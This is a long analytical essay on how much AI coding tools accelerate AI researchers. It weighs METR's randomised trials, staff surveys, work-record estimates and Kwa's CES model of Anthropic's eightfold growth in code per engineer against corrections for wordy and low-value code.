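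### What the share of code leaves out

The share of code that AI writes depends on which code one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. In October 2025, Greenblatt examined this claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

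Even if we knew exactly what share of code AI writes, we couldn't calculate from it how much faster researchers work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code were less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code. One reader replied that developers at good companies check what they merge, and that anything below a fourfold gain would be surprising. But checking only keeps out bad code, so a well-written dashboard will pass review even if hardly anyone needs it.

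The share of code written by AI also leaves out the time people spend on that code. In the invented team, a researcher spends four hours typing 200 core lines and six hours directing and checking the AI's other 800. If those 800 lines took 16 hours to direct and check, as long as writing them by hand, the coding speed-up on core code would fall from 2 to 1, but AI would still write 90% of the code. There is a similar gap between use and gain in reports from Anthropic staff, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive.

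### Which number goes into which formula

Amdahl's law requires the speed-up on the code people would have written without AI and the share of time that coding took before AI. For the invented team, the speed-up is 2 and the share is one half, which gives a researcher speed-up of 1.33. Using the speed-up of 6 on all current code instead would give 1.71. The result also depends on when the time share is measured. Cunningham calculates that a fivefold speed-up on tasks that fill 10% of a person's time raises output by 8.7% if the 10% was measured before AI, but by 40% if it was measured afterwards. Both figures assume, as Amdahl's law does, that people cannot substitute one kind of task for another.

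Kwa (2026) starts from the growth in code per person instead. This growth can differ from the speed-up per hour of coding, because people may spend more or less of their time coding once AI makes it faster.

Greenblatt's conversion takes serial labour acceleration as its input. With the team's figure of 1.5, the overall speed-up is 1.17. Using the current-work figure of 3.5 by mistake gives 1.66, a gain almost four times as large.

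An exponent derived from payroll applies to parallel labour acceleration. If doubling the staff has the same effect as making them work 1.5 times as fast, as in the invented team, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on speed is equivalent to about 0.32 on headcount. That is within the range of labour shares in the AI companies' accounts.

None of these formulas takes current-work acceleration or the share of code written by AI.

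| Quantity to estimate | Input it requires | Value for the invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher speed-up, from coding speed | Coding speed-up on the old mix of code; share of time spent coding before AI | 2; 50% |
| Researcher speed-up, from code volume | Growth in code per person, corrected for low-value code; the same time share | 2 before correction; 50% |
| Research speed-up, with an exponent for speed | Serial labour acceleration; change in experiment compute | 1.5; none |
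| Research speed-up, with an exponent for headcount | Parallel labour acceleration; change in experiment compute | 2; none |
| Overall speed-up | Research speed-up; share of progress that comes from software | 1.25; two thirds |

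## What measurements of AI-assisted coding show

Applying Amdahl's law requires measuring the coding speed-up on work that people would have done even without AI. The most direct way to do this is to collect real tasks, randomly allow or forbid AI on each, and time the work. METR has done this twice with open-source developers.

### Two randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial, which covered AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.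 They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a coding speed-up of 0.84. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

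The developers were free to ignore the AI, so an average slowdown suggests that they misjudged when it would help or cared about something besides time, such as effort. Either possibility weakens the rule from the last section, which assumes that people use AI where it is most useful.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not imply a slowdown in other settings or with later models.

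METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. These are coding speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04. The interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

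METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Besides the developers who held back tasks, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while doing unrelated work, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

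The size of the bias depends on how much work the developers withheld. One of them described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose such tasks fill a fifth of a developer's working time without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on everything else. The whole workload then takes 79% as long with AI, a speed-up of 1.27. If such tasks fill two fifths of the time, the speed-up is 1.62. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. That would rule out a much larger correction for the typical participant, but not for the heaviest users of AI.

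A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), is consistent with this. It found a speed-up of about 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people, under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

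### What staff report

Survey estimates are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

If respondents kept to that last phrase, the fourfold gain is a speed-up on old work, and by the rule from the last section the gain in value would be at least as large. METR's guess that staff think of the tasks they now do with AI implies the opposite. The wording allows METR's reading, because an old project can contain many new tasks, such as building a dashboard for results that the team would once have read from a plain table. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, since many respondents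 may not have thought carefully about the question.

Anthropic's earlier surveys found smaller gains, and most had far fewer respondents. In a 2025 survey of 132 staff, respondents put their productivity gain at 50%. Fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

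Staff can also report a large gain from a model without thinking it could do a colleague's job. In a separate Anthropic survey that METR cites, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months to improve the software around the model.

METR surveyed 349 people from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students (the largest group), 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work from AI at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, was under way in March 2025. The respondents and the trial's developers did different work, but the gap between the survey and trial results is in the direction one would expect if people overestimate how much AI helps them.

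There are other reasons to discount the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

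The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large productivity gain, but METR treats it as weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries and most of the benefit from an employee's AI use goes to the employer.

The first trial offers a crude way to correct such reports. Its developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that factor reduces Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7 and METR's from 2 to 1.3. The factor comes from sixteen people using tools that are now obsolete, and nobody knows whether it still applies. Surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so some of the difference is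 probably real improvement in the tools.

### Estimates from work records

Records of finished work do not depend on anyone's memory, but they do not show how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers have begun to use AI models to estimate this.

METR (2026) tried the method on 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. In a check on only 34 cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates.

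These figures show how much AI speeds up people's current work during the part of the day they spend with the agent. METR regards them as soft upper limits on the gain in productivity. Someone who codes with the agent for four hours at a fourfold saving, and spends four more in meetings, does in eight hours what would take 20 hours unaided, which is 2.5 times as fast. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time in a small sample. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, and METR could not tell whether the extra output was worth much.

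Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It examined the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) of 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken one engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread the hours over the days on which the contributor had recorded the changes. A "contributor-day" in the table is one person's work on one such day.

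| Quarter | Contributor-days | Share worth 12 hours or more | Share worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's main comparison is the rise from 2% to 8% in the last column. The 2% represents only two of 101 days, so the second half of 2025, at about 1%, is a better baseline and makes the rise steeper. No engineer could do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the days counted there are hard to explain without AI unless the estimates or the dates are wrong. Both could be wrong, because the highest of the three estimates for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no independent record of when people did the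 work.

A constant error would not create the trend. If the models always double the true time, the last column counts days worth 12 hours instead of 24, but the share still rises. An error that grows with AI use is more of a concern. Agents may write longer code than people for the same purpose, and the models could count some of the extra length as extra work, although Epoch AI instructed them to judge difficulty and not just size. Because the estimates are based on current work, they are also only an upper limit on the gain. In the latest quarter, three quarters of the days were still worth less than 12 hours.

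OpenAI's September 2026 report covers the company's whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It mostly measures how much agents do. Over 250 working days, the median researcher's agent use, at $600 a day, would cost $150,000, and use at the threshold of the top tenth, at $7,000 a day, would cost $1.75 million. At those prices agents cost as much as additional staff, which suggests that OpenAI thinks they are worth having. But spending is an input to research, as are the 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which include time agents spend on failed attempts.

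The report's data on human interventions bear more directly on productivity. An automated classifier sorted agents' tasks by how long a person would need for them and labelled whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An agent that works for a day may therefore still need some of a researcher's time. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be among the hardest to check.

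OpenAI's count of experiments, which reached a record in August 2026, is closer to research output but harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter equals the compute per experimenter divided by the compute per experiment, so it can rise because the company bought more chips or because people ran smaller tests, even if agents contributed nothing. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, which could account for a large increase. Agents may still have been necessary, because researchers who had to write every experiment by hand might not have been able to use all the new chips. A company-wide average cannot separate these effects, but comparing teams that had similar compute and used agents to different degrees would help. The company's November 2026 follow-up covers its agent use relative to the cost of human labour. It also covers how researchers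 divide their time, which is the other input that Amdahl's law requires.

### From code written to software released

More code is valuable only if it leads to something useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used Microsoft's internal data to identify when they first adopted AI tools. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, which kept most developers whose AI use was unrecorded out of the comparison group. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

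| Output per developer | What it counts | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Code written | 17.3 |
| Files touched | Files with any change | 3.9 |
| Commits | Bundles of related changes that a developer records | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for the shared code | 2.5 |
| Repositories touched | Separate projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions published for users | 1.3 |

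Neither end of the table measures how much faster researchers work. Becker and colleagues pointed out that AI can increase the number of lines of code and commits without increasing productivity, by writing wordier code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. A count of releases can instead understate productivity gains, because a single release may contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

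Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. They model each stage with a CES formula that combines output from the previous stage with human effort, and the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 (ρ = −3). With equal weights, unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only 26%. Actual gains can be larger because agents also do some of the work at later stages. The 0.25 describes software production and should not be used for σ, the elasticity between research labour and experiment compute.

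*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds a similar bottleneck with different data. Chen and Stratton examined 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise proportionally. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew.

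AI researchers may lose less of their productivity gain to review than these developers do, because a script that runs one experiment and is then thrown away needs no release and often no reviewer. But the script still needs chips, and someone has to work out what the result means. GitHub data do not capture either constraint.

### What each design can establish about AI researchers

| Design | What it measures | What it can establish | Main obstacle to applying it to AI researchers |
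|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, with AI allowed at random | Coding speed-up on tasks people chose in advance | Whether AI caused the change in time | Keen users and the most suitable tasks drop out |
| Staff surveys | Perceived speed or value, depending on the question | How gains look across a whole job | People overestimate, and read the question differently |
| Judged work records | Current-work acceleration on recorded work | Whether output per day is growing | New, low-value tasks inflate the figure |
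| Counts of agent use and experiments | Inputs and activity | How working habits have changed | Compute grew at the same time |
| Before-and-after studies of adopters | Growth in output at each stage | Where gains shrink on the way to a product | Adopters may differ from others, and a release is not a finding |

None of the trials above compared staff at a leading AI company with and without AI. These companies hold the most relevant data, but outsiders can seldom publish it in full. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

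The closest trial of researchers' output is in social science. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial in which the company gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over the next six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The free access lasted only two months and changed habits modestly. 42% of the group used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, so the averages include many people who worked much as before.

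In the same study, social scientists who had taken up coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not. Randomly assigned access produced no extra papers, at least over six months, so part of that difference may reflect who chooses to adopt. Studies of GitHub developers face the same problem, although Demirer and colleagues reduced it by matching developers on their earlier activity and checking that non-AI coding tools did not produce the same effect.

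Two smaller exercises used AI research tasks. In one, METR let agents work alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Each agent run cost more than $10,000, but the agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of $3,000 at best. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup used chips inefficiently. The result suggests that agents alone were not yet replacing much of the expert labour on a heavily optimised problem, but it is weak evidence about people who work with agents.

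In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. The pilot avoided the selection problem because everyone had AI and the same task. Both models are newer than the tools in the late-2025 trial, so multiplying that trial's estimates of 1.04 and 1.22 by 1.8 gives a rough update of 1.9 to 2.2. This could be too low because it leaves out the tasks that developers held back and any gain from late-2025 tools to Opus 4.6. It could also be too high because the pilot's task was to make a training script run faster, and AI is unusually good at work with such a clear score. In a similar test at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made a training program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

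## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

The last section ended with a rough updated estimate that AI speeds up coding by a factor of about 2 on tasks people would have done anyway. That figure applies only to the hours people spend coding. A researcher's overall speed-up also depends on how much of the job was coding and on what the researcher does with the hours AI frees.

### The limit set by the rest of the job

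Suppose every experiment needs code and other work, such as reading, design and interpretation, in fixed proportions. Let β be the share of time that coding took before AI, and let coding become *g* times faster. Then Amdahl's law gives

researcher speed-up = 1 / (1 − β + β/*g*)

As *g* grows without limit, the last term vanishes and leaves 1/(1 − β). This ceiling is 1.43 if coding took 30% of the time, 2 if it took half and 3.3 if it took 70%. With β at one half, today's measured coding speed-ups of 1.9 to 2.2 make the researcher only 1.31 to 1.38 times as fast, well below the ceiling of 2.

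Fixed proportions also limit how much code people write. If each experiment needs as much code as before, the amount of code can grow only as fast as the amount of research, so someone who used to spend half their time coding can at most double the code they write. Only someone who used to spend at least 87.5% of their time coding could write eight times as much.

### Anthropic's eightfold figure

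In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines per person had stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself. The introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which includes part of that climb. In a July 2026 note for METR on what the figure implies about researchers, Kwa uses 2021 to 2024 instead. On that baseline, code per person was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

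Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It says it does not reward staff for writing more lines. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, the economist Brad DeLong answered Anthropic's chart with an old, probably apocryphal story about a joint IBM and Microsoft project. IBM claimed to have contributed more because its teams had written more lines, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had reworked.

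The figure is also an average, despite the phrase "typical engineer". Anthropic divides all merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so a few heavy users of AI could account for much of the rise. The total includes code for Anthropic's products and leaves out scripts that researchers run once and never merge. Nobody outside the company knows how much research code output alone has grown.

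Even so, the number is far above the twofold limit that applies when coding takes half the time and is combined with other work in fixed proportions. Either researchers have changed how they combine code with other work, or much of the new code is different from the old code.

### Letting researchers move their time

Kwa's model allows for the first possibility. It uses the CES formula from earlier, with code and non-code work as the two inputs in place of labour and compute. Researchers divide their week between the two so as to get the most research done, both before and after AI arrives, and AI speeds up only the coding. The model then gives two equations:

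*U* = [β*g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

*M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

- *U* is the researcher speed-up.
- *M* is how many times more code each person produces.
- *g* is the coding speed-up, in code per hour.
- β is the share of time that coding took before AI.
- σ is the *task elasticity*, which measures how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work. Kwa uses the same letter as for the elasticity between labour and compute, but it is a different quantity.

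The second equation follows from how researchers divide their time. Code output is code per hour multiplied by hours of coding, so *M* equals *g* times the growth in coding time. If σ is below 1, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers move hours out of coding as it gets faster, and *M* is smaller than *g*. If σ is above 1, they move hours into coding, and *M* is larger than *g*. Setting σ to 0 gives fixed proportions and therefore Amdahl's law.

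When σ is exactly 1, the model becomes Cobb-Douglas and researchers keep their old timetable. Someone who coded for 20 hours of a 40-hour week still does, but produces eight times as much code in those hours and the same amount of other work. The equations reduce to

*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

With β at 0.5 and *M* at 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The next table compares two ways of using the model, both with β set to 0.5. The columns headed "coding 8 times as fast" start from the speed of coding, as a trial would measure it. The other columns start from the amount of code, as in Kwa's note.

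| Task elasticity σ | *U*, coding 8 times as fast | Growth in code, coding 8 times as fast | *U*, 8 times as much code | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times as much code | Share of time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.8 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 2.56 | 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4.2 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 14.2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
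| 3 | 5.70 | 15.8 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

The estimated researcher speed-up more than doubles as σ rises from 0.5 to 2 if it is calculated from coding speed, but rises by only 6% if it is calculated from the amount of code. Kwa therefore prefers to measure code output, which already reflects researchers' decisions about how much more code is worth writing.

The table also helps to narrow down σ. If σ were below 0.5, coding at Anthropic would have to be more than 23 times as fast, and contributors would now have to spend less than 17% of their time coding. Kwa thinks both are unlikely. Anthropic could narrow σ further by measuring the share of time that contributors now spend coding.

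Someone who used to code half the time can at most double their coding hours, so to produce eight times as much code they must code at least four times as fast, whatever σ is. That is about twice the speedup of 1.9 to 2.2 estimated from METR's trials and pilot. Anthropic's staff may gain more than METR's participants did, since they have newer models and more practice with them. But we would also expect a gap of that size if many of the new lines were easier to produce, or less useful, than the lines people wrote before AI.

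### Why the task elasticity hardly matters at eightfold

For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives an approximation, where ln is the natural logarithm:

ln *U* ≈ β ln *M* + β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets combines two opposing effects. If σ is higher, researchers have moved more hours into coding, so coding must have sped up less to produce the same amount of code. This lowers *U* and gives the −ln *M*. But a higher σ also means that extra code is worth more, which raises *U* and gives the (ln *M*)²/2. The two effects cancel when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.4. At *M* = 8 the bracket is 0.08. Multiplying it by β(1 − β), which is 0.25, gives 0.02, so raising σ by 1 changes the researcher speed-up by about 2%.

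Anthropic's figure happens to be close to the one value where the effects cancel. At the 2.5-fold growth of late 2025, raising the task elasticity σ from 0.5 to 2 would have lowered the estimate from 1.72 to 1.45. If code per person reaches thirty times its old level, the same increase will raise the estimate from 3.5 to 8.5. The choice of σ will therefore matter increasingly if the trend continues.

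The time share, β, has no such point where it stops mattering. With eight times as much code and σ at 1, the researcher speed-up is 1.87 if coding took 30% of the time before AI and 4.29 if it took 70%. The speed-up exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time. Kwa sets β to 0.5 because that is roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. A survey today would have to rely on people's memory of how they worked before AI. β also has to describe the same people as the code figure, because a group that includes product engineers may have spent more of the week coding than researchers did.

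Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't speed up non-code work, so the estimate is too low if AI helps with reading or analysis. A speed-up of 1.3 on the non-code half of the job would raise the estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Unequal gains on important and unimportant code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than it speeds up writing code for a large training run, where a mistake could waste days of compute. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, which are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes coding gets 27 times faster, high-stakes coding gets three times faster.

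If researchers used to spend half their coding time on low-stakes code, writing eight times as many lines requires speed-ups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for the rest, and the researcher speed-up falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Kwa's estimates range from 2.66, if 30% of coding time went to low-stakes code, to 2.33, if 90% did. Shares outside that range seem implausible to Kwa because a lower one would require low-stakes coding to be more than 45 times as fast, and a higher one would leave little time for the large experiments and code review that AI research involves.

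The model behind this range is slightly inconsistent. Kwa's formula for the value of code implies that researchers divided their coding time badly before AI, unless they split it evenly, while the rest of the model assumes they divided it well. With weights that match that assumption, the estimates run from 2.40 at a 30% share to 2.76 at a 90% share. With either set of weights, unequal gains alone do not bring the researcher speed-up below 2.

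In a more extreme pattern, AI might speed up a small amount of low-stakes code more than twentyfold and do almost nothing for the rest. Kwa thinks this is unlikely because people now write very little code by hand, and they would have had no reason to stop writing it by hand if AI did not help. This argument is reasonable if people delegate coding to save time, but they may also do so to save effort.

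### Wordier code

METR's first trial gives some idea of how wordy AI's code is. Ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. By Kwa's central estimate, they added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this estimate sketchy because it comes from ten people using models from early 2025.

Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 to correct for wordiness leaves a 4.4-fold increase. The simple formula then gives a researcher speed-up of 2.09, and Kwa's version with unequal gains gives 1.84 to 2.08. This much wordiness would be enough to put the estimate at about 2.

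Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier to their users. The rise from 2.5 to 8 must therefore come mostly from something else. Even if the whole of the first 2.5-fold increase were padding, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would give a researcher speed-up of 1.79. Kwa points out that this reply is weaker if coding becomes so fast that researchers stop reading the code, because nobody then notices when it gets longer.

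### Code that adds little to research

New code can be concise and correct and still contribute almost nothing. Kwa's examples from METR, the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier, include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching agents work, and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they probably advanced research by much less than four researcher-years.

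Some new code exists only because people have so many agents to manage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond by building tools to keep track of the agents. These tools may be well worth having, but they are partly overhead from using AI, and measuring AI's benefits by merged lines counts them as a gain.

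Kwa replies that the CES formula already discounts extra code, because each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts. The reasoning used for the invented team's extras also sets a minimum value for this code. If AI makes a dashboard 25 times as fast to build, the dashboard must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes equally long by hand. The discount could still be as large as 96%.

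### Coding for its own sake

Every version of the model depends on researchers spending their time where it helps research most. Kwa also doubts this, because people may code more when directing agents is fun or the company encourages it. Inexperience, which explains part of the slowdown in METR's first trial, does not apply at Anthropic, but enjoyment could.

The effect could be large. Suppose coding used to fill half the week and now fills three quarters, only because people like it. Other work then falls by half. With σ at 1, eight times the code and half the other work produce √(8 × 0.5), or 2 times as much research, instead of 2.83. Time-use data alone could not reveal this. If σ were 1.5, researchers who cared only about results would spend about 70% of their time coding, and their researcher speed-up would be 2.86. The same split of time can mean that code is a good substitute for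 other work or that people write too much code, but in Kwa's model it always implies the former.

Changes in who contributes code are a smaller worry. Output per contributor could rise because occasional contributors dropped out of the count, or fall because salespeople started to code. But Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a changing mix of people cannot fully explain the increase.

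### How much of the new code counts

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a speed-up of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the new code has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's argument fails. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about which employees the figure covers.

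The table applies the simple formula, with σ at 1, to these corrections.

| Growth in useful code per person | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (every new line counts in full) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| 4.4 (AI code is 1.83 times as wordy) | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
| 2.7 (1.5 times as wordy, and half has little value) | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.99 |

The bottom row is close to Greenblatt's April 2026 estimate of 1.55. The same Redwood Research post gives 1.75 for research engineering alone, but this includes planning software and meeting other engineers, so it is not a speed-up for coding alone. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures Project's team has a similar estimate to Greenblatt's.

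Greenblatt gives reasons for these numbers but does not derive them. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published shortly before the Redwood post, he accepts that AI can cut the human time for many tasks by a factor of 3 to 10. He thinks the overall gain is much smaller because other tasks speed up much less and people have shifted towards work where AI helps most. He also considers AI-assisted code sloppier, less reliable and less well understood than code that engineers write themselves. Anthropic's account of code quality is more favourable. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

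If β is 0.5 and σ is 1, the dispute is about how much of the eightfold output is equivalent to code from before AI. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 requires 78% of it to count, a researcher speed-up of 2 requires half, and Greenblatt's 1.55 requires 30%. Greenblatt wrote at the start of April, so the previous quarter's 5.8-fold growth may be the fairer comparison, in which case 1.55 requires 41%. Given the wordiness in METR's trial and the many examples of marginal code, discounting half the lines is plausible, and discounting only a fifth is less so. That makes 2.5 look high for the effect of coding alone. But a speed-up near 2 needs no unusual assumptions, and any help from AI with the other half of the job would add to it.

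Both estimates were consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's conversion turns researcher speed-ups of 2.83 and 1.55 into research speed-ups of 1.77 and 1.27, respectively. By November the statement looked out of date, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

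## How cheap code changes what compute can achieve

An exponent such as Greenblatt's 0.55 summarises how much research speeds up when staff work faster and the supply of chips stays the same, but not how the speedup happens. If experiments already occupy every chip, a team that only writes the same experiments sooner will wait longer for them to run. To gain anything, the team has to learn more from each unit of compute, and most ways of doing that require code.

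### Where the savings come from

Automated coding can save compute by finding mistakes before a run instead of after it. An agent can review the code, try it on a tiny model and compare the results with those of a working version. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who imagined a company where each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. According to the interviews, bugs waste little time in large runs, because teams usually try the code at a small scale first. The saving should be greater in small runs and in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and reward and the code tends to have more bugs. One interviewee also counted as bugs experiments that work but answer a misguided question, which better code would not prevent.

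Agents can also watch a run and stop it early. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) note in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, that even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. If runs that turn out to be useless take up 20% of a team's compute, stopping them a quarter of the way through frees 15% of its compute, enough for about 1.18 times as many experiments. However, stopping early risks discarding methods that start badly and do well later. Agents can help after a failure, too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days.

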